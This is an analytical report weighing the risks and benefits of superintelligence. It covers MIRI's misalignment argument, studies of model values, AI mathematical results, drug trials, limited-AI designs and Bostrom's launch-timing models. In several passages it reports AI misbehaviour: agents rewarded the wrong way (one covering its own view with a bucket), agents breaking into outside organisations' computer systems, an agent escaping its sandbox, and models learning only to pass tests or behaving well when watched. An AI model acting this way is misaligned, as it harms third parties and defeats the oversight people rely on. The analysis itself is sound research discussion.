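Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw nearly the opposite conclusion in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligence, and Soares is its president. MIRI's *The Problem* presents much of the same argument.

According to MIRI, a machine that can finish long, difficult projects will behave as if it has goals, whether or not it has anything like human desires. The chess program Stockfish keeps playing to win and changes its plans whenever its opponent blocks them. Long projects in the real world require the same persistence. A machine with that persistence would treat people who tried to stop it or change its goal as obstacles.

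Developers can't directly write the right goal into such a machine, because they don't write its inner workings. They set up a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the machine's behaviour scores well, and nobody fully understands the result. The developers may reward the wrong thing, or they may reward the right thing and still get a machine that pursues something else.

Thorstad describes small examples of both kinds of failure. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it put a bucket over its head. Researchers trained another agent to open chests with keys, but it also came to value the keys themselves. When they put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. The second kind worries MIRI more, because the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct.

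MIRI's main analogy is with evolution, which selected our ancestors for how many descendants they left. People came to want things that used to go along with having descendants, such as sweet and fatty food, rather than descendants above all else. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares says this taste led people to eat healthily until new technology gave them Oreos and Doritos. A small gap between what people wanted and what evolution favoured grew large once people had more options. He expects the helpfulness of today's AI to fail in a similar way when machines become much more capable.

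On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares grant that learning from human writing makes machines more likely to care about human concepts, but they add that "this doesn't help much". They compare the effect to asking a million monkeys at typewriters for one act of *Hamlet* instead of all of Shakespeare, which makes the odds astronomically better but still hopeless. They also explain that a model could learn to predict exactly what an angry person will do without becoming angry itself.

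Developers reward some behaviour, discourage the rest and try again, so monkeys typing at random are a poor comparison. Animal breeding may be a better comparison than evolution, because breeders could see what they were getting and correct it. People bred wolves into dogs by keeping the friendlier animals in each generation, and most dogs are still friendly in cities, which no wolf was adapted to. But no dog was ever smarter than its breeder, or able to work out that people kept the friendly puppies. MIRI makes a similar point about testing, arguing that you learn little about whether someone would abuse power by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching.

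Thorstad objects that the known cases of machines learning the wrong goal mostly involve simple systems in narrow settings, and that none comes close to the failure a catastrophe would require. He expects broader training to make large errors less likely. A machine can also be misaligned without being much of a threat, for example if it cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. MIRI would answer that a powerful enough machine pursues whatever it cares about to extremes, so even a small error leaves no room for people. That is true of a machine with one goal and no limits, but much less clear for one with many values that moderate each other.

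A Lawfare review of the book calls its central thesis unproven, partly because nobody knows how hard alignment is. That seems fair. Yudkowsky and Soares give good reasons to doubt that developers can know what goals they have produced, but weaker reasons to be nearly certain that those goals would be fatal.

### Evidence from current models

Researchers can at least study the values of existing models. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models six moral dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug that could save his dying wife. They sorted the models' explanations using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning. The lowest stages concern punishment and self-interest, the middle ones concern other people's expectations and the law, and the highest concern rights and universal principles.

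About half of typical human answers are at stage 4, which emphasises rules and social order. In this study, 86% of the models' answers were at stage 5 or 6, including most of those from the smallest model. Asking the models to reason step by step, or to answer as a moral philosopher, made no significant difference. Most models gave reasons that roughly matched their choices, but a few, including Meta's Llama 4 Scout, gave high-minded reasons for choices that the researchers placed at a lower stage. Kasat and colleagues suspect that training teaches models to sound morally mature without reasoning that way, which they call "moral ventriloquism".

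The evidence for ventriloquism is suggestive at best. Language models did the scoring, and similar training may have biased them toward the same lofty language. It is also hard to say what a "lower-stage choice" is, because in Kohlberg's theory a person's stage depends on their reasons, and people at any stage may decide to steal the drug or not to. The high scores are still a useful warning. If nearly every model can talk like a moral philosopher, we can learn almost nothing from eloquent answers about which models would behave well, and a more capable model would presumably be at least as eloquent.

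Anthropic has tested whether moral training changes what models do as well as what they say. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people who faced ethical dilemmas. The models' own misconduct in a test built around fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero, although giving advice is quite different from facing temptation. Training on stories about AIs that behave well also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic thinks Claude should act and why. Training a model on cases that closely resembled the test improved its behavior on the test but not in separate audits.

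These results count against the bleakest reading of Yudkowsky and Soares, since some good behaviour carried over to situations that the training had not covered. They also support part of the pair's argument, because the most direct training produced a model that had mostly learned to pass the test. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic was less encouraging in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), where he wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts suggest that some training methods generalize much better than others, and that developers can't yet count on any of them. We can't tell from either account whether good behaviour would survive in a machine that understood its training better than its trainers did.

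In 2026, AI agents that several companies were testing broke into outside organisations' computer systems. Anthropic concluded that its own models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, though it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

These incidents are evidence against Heylighen's view that models choose only steps that people would find acceptable. The agents had learned from human writing that breaking into other people's computers is wrong, but they did it anyway when it seemed to serve their task. The incidents don't show that the agents wanted power for its own sake, or that they would have harmed people on a large scale to get it, so Thorstad's third claim remains unproven. We also can't infer much from the lack of concealment about more capable machines, which would have more to gain by hiding their actions and would be better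 at it. But even without a secret plan, a far more capable agent that pursued an ordinary task just as recklessly could do far more damage before anyone stopped it.

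## What could be gained, and whether it takes a superintelligence

A superintelligence that might do great damage could still be worth building if its benefits were large enough, and even some fierce critics expect great benefits from one that worked as intended. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström worries that the race to build one may kill him before he is 65, but he also writes that the prospects for radically longer lives "do look excellent" if its builders succeed in aligning it. People disagree more about how fast the benefits would come and whether they require a superintelligence.

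### More minds, more discoveries

Dario Amodei of Anthropic describes the promised gains in the most detail, in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, running as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, and calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He rejects both the idea that it would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. For each kind of work, he asks how much extra intelligence would help and what else the work needs, since an air force that has run out of planes gains nothing from more pilots.

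Amodei thinks it would help a great deal in biology. He estimates that more than half of all progress there comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. A small number of researchers make these discoveries, often more than one each, which suggests skill more than luck. Some discoveries also come years later than they could have. Biologists learned of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, in the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. Amodei concludes that enough talented minds could make such discoveries ten times as fast, fitting the next 50 to 100 years of biology into five to ten. He expects cures or prevention for nearly all infectious diseases, most cancers and most mental illness. He doubts that a century of progress could fit into one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results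 of others.

The CRISPR example is weaker than it looks because biologists spent much of those 25 years finding out what the system did. Experiments didn't show that it protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, and researchers didn't show how to aim it at a chosen stretch of DNA until 2012. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have needed many of the same experiments, but would perhaps have thought of them in less than 20 years.

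Faster research should also bring wealth. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei suggests that economies might grow by 10% to 20% a year, which would double their size in roughly four to seven years. In 2024 he described 20% growth as a "dream scenario" for poor countries. At that rate, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa would rise from about $2,000 to about $12,400 in ten years if the population stayed the same, which is close to China's level. He is less confident about this than about medicine, because growth also depends on honest officials and working institutions, which laboratory research can't produce.

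AI could help with other global dangers, through quicker vaccines against new diseases, cheaper clean energy and ways to remove carbon from the air. But Amodei sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour peace or democracy, since both sides in a conflict can use it, and it makes propaganda and surveillance easier.

### The forecasts so far

Amodei's five to ten years begin when AI of this kind arrives, which he thought could happen as early as 2026. In the more recent *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expected it to arrive if current trends held for another year or two, so it is too early to judge his medical forecasts. The American economy is growing by far less than 10% a year. It is also too early to judge his 2025 warning that AI could displace half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, August 2026) found that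 employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers.

One part of Amodei's forecast, that powerful AI would prove unsolved theorems, came true early. In January 2026 he wrote that models were only beginning to make progress on them. By December, models had settled several of the best-known problems in mathematics.

In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991. A wave can concentrate sharply at one moment, as light does at the focus of a lens, and the conjecture limits how much it can concentrate on average over a period of time. The proof also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to point in every direction. Mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only the year before. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*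 (October 2026) dates the discovery to 18 October. A version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, followed a day later.

On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP about four hours apart. The problem concerns the permanent and the determinant, two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. Picking one number from each row, without using any column twice, and multiplying them together gives a product. The permanent is the sum of the products for every possible choice. The determinant is the same sum, except that half of the products are subtracted. Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, calculates that the table with rows 1, 2, 3; 4, 5, 6; and 7, 8, 9 has a determinant of 0 and a permanent of 450.

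A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 billion billion such products. A shortcut gives its determinant in a few thousand steps, but the work in every known method for the permanent keeps doubling as the table grows. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no fast method for the permanent exists using only addition and multiplication, and the two companies' models proved his conjecture. The proofs don't settle the more famous question of P and NP, which is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. Naru News explains in *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) that ordinary computers can manipulate strings of 0s and 1s in any way, which leaves more room for shortcuts. Tom Gur at Cambridge thinks the result goes far beyond earlier mathematical techniques, according to *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*, a Chinese newspaper report (Zhang, 2026).

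On 4 December OpenAI released six papers in which a model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture says that every smooth space with the overall shape of a four-dimensional sphere also matches that sphere smoothly, with no creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres that don't. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) reports that the proof checker Lean accepted the central theorem. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison, 2026) explains that there are two proofs. The one checked in Lean uses monopoles, an idea from physics. The other follows a programme that Morrison, a former research mathematician, had helped to develop, so earlier human work still mattered.

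These results are the strongest evidence so far that machines can find knowledge that people looked for and couldn't find, though none of them cures a disease.

### Why a drug takes longer than a proof

Proofs are the clearest case of work that a program can check, so little is lost when a model's attempt fails. No existing program can tell whether a new drug is safe, so people have to take it and wait to see its effects.

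In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Amodei guessed that trials might take about a year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo (2026) replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that Amodei is confusing a trial's chance of success with its speed. About 90% of the drugs that enter trials fail. Better candidates would mean fewer wasted trials, but each trial would still have to recruit patients, treat them and track their outcomes.

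Each of them is partly right. Suppose 1% of older people in a region break a hip each year, and researchers give 1,000 of them a drug and another 1,000 a placebo. If the drug halves the risk, they can expect about five fractures in the drug group and ten in the placebo group after a year. Even if the drug did nothing, 15 fractures would split at least that unevenly about 30% of the time, so the trial would have to be much larger or longer to show that the drug works. If the drug prevents every fracture, the expected result is zero against ten, a split that would happen by chance in only about one in 500 trials. Amodei is right that very effective drugs need less testing. But a new drug often has to beat an existing treatment that already prevents many fractures, and a one-year trial can't reveal harm that starts in the third year.

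Osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones, is a useful test of his optimism because researchers can already predict which drugs will work. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, and drugs that help the rats usually help people. About 84% of large final trials of osteoporosis drugs succeed, compared with 58% for drugs in general. Yet Teslo finds only two candidates left in late-stage development. Those trials need 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and cost $500 million to $1 billion, so companies invest elsewhere. Regulators could shorten the wait by accepting a rise in bone density as a sign that a drug will prevent fractures, but the effort to persuade them took 12 years. The science was ready long before that, but the trial data were scattered among companies, and none of them had much reason to pay for work that would help them all.

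The first drugs designed with AI show the same imbalance. Insilico Medicine, a biotechnology company, took about 18 months to choose a protein to target in a fatal lung disease and design a molecule that attacks it, using AI for both. Tests in people began in 2021, but Xu, Ren and colleagues didn't report the results of a 12-week trial with 71 patients until 2025, in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*. Patients on the best-performing dose could breathe out 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. The result is promising, but a trial that small and short can't show whether the drug keeps people alive.

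Amodei's 2026 essay on policy comes closer to Teslo's view. He says a drug usually takes seven to eight years to get past regulators, and he expects a surge of new candidates to "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it. He wants regulators to prepare standards for accepting computer simulations in place of some tests. Teslo points out that such simulations need a lot of data from human trials. She recommends Australia's rules for early trials, which governments could copy without AI. Under those rules, an ethics committee approves a study and the regulator is only notified, so researchers can start about twice as fast as in the United States.

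### The sceptical case

The 2025 paper *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* extends this doubt to all the great problems that people hope a superintelligence will solve. Animals are intelligent in many different ways, each useful in its own surroundings, so more intelligence in general would not necessarily help with any particular problem. A machine with every possible mental ability might help, but nobody knows how to build one, and its calculations might take too long to be useful. A more limited machine might be built sooner but could lack the abilities the problem needs.

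The paper's best argument is that climate change and poverty may have no solution that would work, be morally acceptable to those affected, and arrive in time. Both persist largely because many people and governments act in their own short-term interest. A machine able to find a solution would also need freedom to set its own goals, and might then choose goals that are bad for people. The paper concludes that it would be reckless to worsen climate change now by building more data centres, as the former Google chief Eric Schmidt has suggested, in the hope that the resulting AI will fix it.

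Parts of this case have not held up. The paper argued that there was no good reason to expect skill with language to turn into scientific creativity, but models that began as predictors of text have now settled problems that mathematicians could not solve for decades. Its suggestion that trying to build superintelligence could cause human extinction through climate change is also hard to believe. The International Energy Agency's *Energy and AI* (2025) estimates that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024 and projects that they will use just under 3% by 2030.

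The argument about cooperation is stronger, though technology can make cooperation easier. Solar panels became about 90% cheaper in the 2010s, and governments that had promised little began to install them because the panels saved money. AI could help in the same way by finding better batteries or cheaper ways to make steel. But a system that searches for battery materials doesn't have to outperform people at virtually everything.

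### Counting only the extra gain

The gains from superintelligence are best measured against what people could achieve using less dangerous systems, because only the difference counts in favour of taking the extra risk. Supporters often measure them against the world as it is now. Suppose a superintelligence could design a drug in a day, a weaker system would need a year, and testing would take seven years in either case. Patients would get the drug after about seven years instead of eight, a gain of one year, although unaided scientists might have needed decades. The advantage would be much larger for drugs that the weaker system would never find.

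The mathematical results do not fit this comparison neatly. At least one of the models that produced them, a research version of Claude, belongs to a general-purpose family, which suggests that broad training helps even with specialised work. But a system that only writes proofs for Lean to check does not need a bank account, internet access or plans that extend beyond the problem. Some of the most impressive achievements of 2026 might therefore be possible without deploying a powerful agent.

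**Narrow systems.** The simplest alternative is a system superhuman in one field. In *A Deep Learning Approach to Antibiotic Discovery*, Stokes, Yang and colleagues (2020) measured how some 2,300 molecules affected the growth of bacteria and trained a program to predict the effect of others. From a library of about 6,000 compounds, it picked out halicin, a failed diabetes drug, which killed several dangerous bacteria in mice. The program only scores molecules, so it can't deceive anyone or resist shutdown.

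The program's makers give up breadth. It would never have found that a bacterial immune system could edit human genes, and if Amodei is right, hundreds of discoveries remain to be made through connections of that kind. Narrow systems also need plenty of data in their field. Restricting a machine to one field removes the danger that it will seek power, but its users may still do terrible things with it. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) set a drug-design program to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it, and within six hours it had proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX.

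**Bundles of services.** In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that people could get nearly all the benefits of general AI from many specialised services. A government planning a railway could ask separate services to propose routes, estimate costs and look for flaws in the proposals, and officials would then choose. Each service would have a fixed task, a budget and a time limit, and would stop when it had finished. Other services could do AI research, so progress could speed up without any machine that improves itself for its own ends. The bundle could do more than a collection of narrow tools, because together the services could take on almost any task, including creating new services. Unlike Goldfeder and colleagues' superhuman adaptable intelligence, Drexler's proposal doesn't need one system that can learn everything.

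The drawback is that no single system understands the whole project, so the services may fit together badly or miss problems that no one service is responsible for. Services that check one another may also miss the same errors, especially if one company trained them all. Drexler's forecast has been only half right. Companies do mostly use AI for tasks with a definite end, but a single general model now translates, programs and does chemistry, because training one large model on everything has worked better than many people expected.

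**Scientist AI.** Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, proposes a system that understands the world but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a design with two parts. The first proposes theories that could explain the data. The second answers questions by averaging over the plausible theories, and gives each answer as a probability. If a web page states that a diet cures cancer, the system should accept only that somebody wrote this, and look for the reason, which may be that the writer sells the diet. A chatbot trained to imitate people may also pick up their motives, which Bengio hopes to avoid.

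Scientists could ask such a system which theories fit their results, and which experiment would best tell the theories apart. It could also serve as a safeguard on other AI systems by estimating the chance that an agent's next action will cause serious harm, and blocking the action if the chance is too high. The limit would have to be very strict. Even with a limit of one in a million, an agent that took a million actions, each just under the limit, would have a 63% chance of causing serious harm at least once.

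The system would not act independently, so people or other machines would have to carry out the experiments. The design could fail if training produced hidden goals after all, or if the system's answers changed the events they predicted, as a forecast of a bank run can start one. People could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would most probably achieve their aim and having a program carry it out. In June 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. In January 2026 he told *Fortune* that he had become much more optimistic about finding a technical solution. His optimism is weak evidence, since he founded the organisation, and the real test is whether a system built this way can answer hard scientific questions as well as the leading companies' models do.

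**Humanist superintelligence.** Microsoft wants to keep the word "superintelligence" but narrow its meaning. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs the company's AI division, wrote in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (November 2025) that it should solve particular problems, stay within limits, always serve people and not have a high degree of autonomy. His main example is medicine. A Microsoft system had correctly diagnosed about 85% of a set of very difficult published cases, while experienced doctors averaged about 20%, though they had to work without colleagues or reference books.

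A superb AI diagnostician would be valuable even if it didn't run a hospital. But "humanist" describes what Microsoft intends without explaining how engineers would achieve it. The other designs restrict a machine's field, its tasks or its ability to act. Microsoft would instead have to decide with each new product how much autonomy is too much, while rivals sell products with more of it. Suleyman acknowledges that he has heard no reassuring explanation of how to contain a system designed to keep getting smarter.

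**More intelligent people.** People could also try to raise their own intelligence. *AI as IA* distinguishes real enhancement from using a tool, since a calculator gives the right answer without making anyone better at arithmetic. AI advisers fall in between. One proposed adviser would monitor a person's body and surroundings and warn them when tiredness or bias was likely to distort a decision. Another would question them, as Socrates did, until they had thought the matter through. Brain-computer interfaces go further by connecting the brain directly to a machine. They already let some paralysed people control a tablet or a wheelchair by thinking, and Elon Musk hopes they will one day give people superhuman intelligence.

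The main attraction of enhancing people is that they would still have human feelings and concerns. But implants can cause bleeding, infection and brain damage. Criminals might hijack them, and employers or armies might pressure people into having them. A company could design an adviser to nudge users towards its own products. Some of the proposed advisers would also need superhuman moral reasoning, so they would require much of the technology they are supposed to replace.

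Parents who use IVF could instead select embryos for intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom calculated in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014) that picking the best of ten embryos could add about 11.5 IQ points if scientists knew the effect of every relevant gene. Karavani, Zuk and colleagues estimated in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) a gain of about 2.5 points with the genetic knowledge then available. Enhancement could produce better scientists and perhaps wiser leaders, but only if people were willing to wait some 20 years for the children to grow up, while the length of task that AI can complete doubles within months.

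### Whether tools stay tools

The main objection to all the limited designs is that somebody will turn them into agents, because agents make more money. Gwern Branwen made this case in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016). Suppose a project takes 1,000 steps and a person needs five minutes to approve each one. The approvals alone would take 83 hours, or about two working weeks, while a competitor whose agent needs no approval may finish the same day. Branwen adds that agents also become better at thinking, because they can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and what to practise. If so, a company that builds only tools gives up intelligence as well as speed. Recent developments support his argument, since the leading companies started with chatbots that answered questions and soon gave them the ability to browse, write files and run programs.

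One reply, which follows from Drexler's work, is that customers want agents for particular jobs and have no use for one with ambitions of its own. An agent that books a trip can stop when it has the tickets. This is true of many products, but customers keep asking agents to do longer jobs, and an agent that manages a five-year project has to keep working for years.

Profit also depends on the rules. Drug companies would earn more if they could skip trials, but the law requires them. Governments could make companies liable for whatever their agents do, which could make a careful tool the cheaper product. This works only if governments can detect violations, and a company can turn a tool into an agent on its own computers without outsiders noticing.

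Bengio replies that companies could still use agents, and keep most of the earnings from them, with a non-agentic AI guarding against harm. The guard would need to foresee harm at least as well as the agents could devise it, which becomes harder as the agents improve.

The pressure also varies with the kind of work. In share trading, programming and war, a delay of a few minutes can decide who wins. In medicine, a scientist can spend an afternoon reviewing the plan for a five-year trial and barely delay it. Amodei would object that the real acceleration comes from AI that does the whole of a biologist's job, including designing and directing experiments, and that a tool for analysing data would achieve much less. People couldn't review every experiment if millions of copies were at work, but they could review the ones that involve patients or dangerous organisms, which are slow enough to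 allow it. Limited systems therefore look most practical in medicine, where Amodei expects the greatest benefits, and least practical in the fields where an uncontrolled agent could do the most harm.

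## Weighing the gains against the risk of catastrophe

Some gains may come only from a superintelligence, but a superintelligence might also kill everyone. Weighing the gains against that risk requires a common scale. The philosopher who did most to publicise the danger has proposed using years of life.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery. The patient may die on the operating table, but will probably die within months without the operation. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because someone who declines to play is safe, whereas about 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence.

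### Life expectancy with and without a launch

Bostrom supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He assumes that a superintelligence that worked as intended could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, so someone who stayed that healthy would live another 1,400 years on average. He then compares never launching a superintelligence with launching one now, at a risk x that everybody dies immediately. Launching gives (1 − x) × 1,400 expected years of life, which is more than 40 if x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

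The limit is high because the assumed gain is very large. If superintelligence added only 20 years to a remaining life expectancy of 40, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life were also twice as good afterwards, those 60 years would count as 120, and the limit would be 1 − 40/120, or 67%.

Bostrom does not conclude that a 97% risk is acceptable. The calculation leaves out the option of waiting for a safer system and counts a 1,400-year life as exactly 35 times as valuable as a 40-year one. He drops both simplifications in his later models.

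### What waiting buys

Delaying launch gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people it might have saved die in the meantime. Bostrom assumes that everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before launch, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life, and that the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, launching after eight months maximizes life expectancy. If it starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years. Very fast safety progress shortens the best wait because the risk is soon small. Very slow progress usually shortens it too, because waiting reduces the risk so little.

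He then adds further considerations. Each row of this table keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Risk starts at 20%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 10% a year | Starts at 50%, falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years | launch at once |
| Later years count for less, by 3% a year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
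| Life is twice as good after launch | launch at once | 6.7 years | launch at once |
| People are averse to risk | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

Discounting means giving less weight to years that are further off. It lengthens the waits in the second row because it reduces the value of a very long life. At 3% a year, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now. A 1,400-year life is then worth only 1.8 times as much as a 40-year one, and the highest risk of catastrophe at which launching now is better than never launching falls from 97% to about 44%.

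Risk aversion matters because most people would refuse a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom adjusts for it using a typical figure from health research. Someone that cautious would refuse the coin toss but accept a 39% chance of immediate death for a 61% chance of doubling their remaining years. Many people would surely refuse that as well, so the adjustment may be too small.

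### A simpler model of waiting

The following model is a simplified version of Bostrom's, made for this report as an illustration. The best launch date in this model is the one that gives a person the highest chance of living to see a successful launch, without counting the value of the years before it.

Let p be the risk of catastrophe if people launch the AI today, r the yearly rate at which safety work reduces that risk, and m the yearly rate at which people die of other causes. Waiting reduces the risk at a rate of r × p. It also causes an expected loss at a rate of m × (1 − p), because people who die while waiting miss a launch that would have succeeded with probability 1 − p. Waiting is worthwhile until p falls to m/(m + r), where the two rates are equal.

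With r at 10% and m at 2.5%, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 0.025/0.125, or 20%. A risk that starts at 50% takes about nine years to fall that far, close to Bostrom's figure of 9.4 years.

These figures assume a person-affecting moral view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now or will exist whatever we choose. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choice, including the later generations that extinction would prevent. On that view, m should be the yearly risk that humanity dies out from some other cause, such as an engineered plague, because individual deaths don't end humanity's future. If that yearly risk is 0.1%, the best time to launch is after 39 years, when the risk from launching is about 1%.

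| Rate at which the risk falls | Person-affecting view (m = 2.5%) | Impersonal view (m = 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% a year | launch at once, at 50% | at 4.8%, after 118 years |
| 10% a year | at 20%, after 9 years | at 1%, after 39 years |
| 30% a year | at 7.7%, after 6 years | at 0.3%, after 17 years |

Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the technology and still disagree by decades about when to launch it. On the impersonal view, waiting forever isn't best, since a constant risk from other causes would eventually destroy humanity. The best launch date also depends on m, the yearly risk from those other causes, which nobody knows. If weaker AI systems made plagues easier to engineer and raised m to 1% a year, the best time to launch in the middle row would be after 17 years, at a risk of 9%.

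### Moving fast and then pausing

Bostrom doubts that safety research will progress steadily. Until a system capable of superintelligence exists, researchers have to work on weaker ones. Once it exists, they can study it before releasing it and use it to help with the research. In one of his scenarios, the risk then falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next 12 months, 5% a year for five years and 2% a year after that. A risk of 50% would fall to 35% after 3.6 months and 26% after about 16 months, but would still be 20% after more than six years. Under his model, the best time to launch in this scenario is after about 16 months.

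Because the finished system allows such rapid progress, reaching that stage sooner is often better in the model as well. Bostrom sums up the advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards AGI, then be ready to pause briefly before releasing it at full scale.

This advice depends on the burst of progress, whose size he assumes. If the burst doesn't come, hurrying only brings the danger closer. The model also places all the danger at launch, which assumes that researchers could study an unreleased superintelligence in perfect safety. That assumption is already doubtful for much weaker systems, since OpenAI's agent escaped from its sandbox during training and testing. It is also hard to call a launch cautious when it has a 26% risk of killing everyone.

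Bostrom's model is more realistic when it includes safety tests, since nobody will know the exact risk. He assumes that a system's chance of failing each test equals its risk, so a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone has an 80% chance of passing. The best policy is to launch soon after good results and wait after bad ones. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about five years and cuts the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, testing shortens the wait by two years and slightly raises the risk. Such tests would be much less useful if a dangerous system behaved well whenever it detected that people were watching.

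Medical progress would also lengthen the best pause. If death rates fell to those of healthy 20-year-olds before launch, the best pause for a 50% risk in the first scenario would grow from 16 months to more than six years. So if limited AI systems can produce good treatments for ageing, waiting for superintelligence would do less harm.

### Future people and other preferences

Bostrom answered several of the many objections readers raised when *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* appeared on the forum LessWrong. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have staked humanity's survival on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it may deserve some votes in a "moral parliament", which divides votes among all plausible moral views, so it is worth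 working out what the view implies. He added that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on distant generations. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding whether humanity dies out.

Another reader tested how much this matters by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a risk that starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best launch date moves from eight months away to 11 years away. People could still expect to live another 1,008 years, down from 1,120. The advice to launch almost immediately is therefore fragile, because it assumes that people care less about the future than almost any parent does.

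Counting years of life also leaves out other things people want. Those mentioned by Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, are happy lives for people's children, a world that doesn't end, and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but may be roughly offset by concern for ageing parents, which favours hurrying. He thought AI might help people understand the world, and that the wish for the world to continue belonged in a separate analysis of extinction, which he has not written. But living people have that wish now, so it matters even if only their interests count.

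Another objection builds on Bostrom's remark that the risk could represent the share of people who die. Killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% another 1,400 years would then count as a gain in the simplest model. Bostrom answered that the model only calculates life expectancy, and that killing people may be morally different from allowing a technology to develop, even if the expected results are the same. He thereby avoids endorsing mass murder, but he also concedes that life expectancy can't settle what people may do to one another.

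Häggström objects most strongly to the paper's failure to discuss consent. He thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, and he finds the omission shockingly elitist. He also accuses Bostrom of publishing reckless recommendations while keeping the option of disowning them as mere calculations. On LessWrong, Bostrom compared his models to information for a patient, who would still make the final decision. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but people who reject the risk can't opt out of it the way a patient can refuse surgery if someone else decides to build the AI.

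### Who would gain most

The best launch date differs from person to person. In the simpler model, with the risk starting at 50% and falling by 10% a year, someone with ten years left to live would want to launch at once. Someone with 60 years left would want to wait about 12 years, until the risk had fallen to 14%. Bostrom adds that people who are sick, poor or miserable have less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off would generally favour an earlier launch.

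The opposite conclusion follows if about 70 years of life is enough for anyone. The old would then have little to gain from an early launch, which could kill the young before they reach that age. Bostrom rejects this view, arguing that people value old age less only because it usually brings illness and loneliness. Even when ill, many old people still value the time they have left. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

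All these gains depend on who gets the treatments. If only 3,000 billionaires lived for another 1,400 years, the average life expectancy of eight billion people would rise by less than five hours. Anyone who claims that superintelligence would help the poor most therefore also needs to argue that its owners would share it.

### Why longer lives count for more than wealth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Jones (2023) asks how much risk people should accept for the sake of wealth. The paper assumes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People should then keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, when the expected loss from the 1% risk equals the gain from 10% more consumption. Jones puts the ratio for Americans today at about six, with a year of life worth $250,000 and yearly consumption of $40,000.

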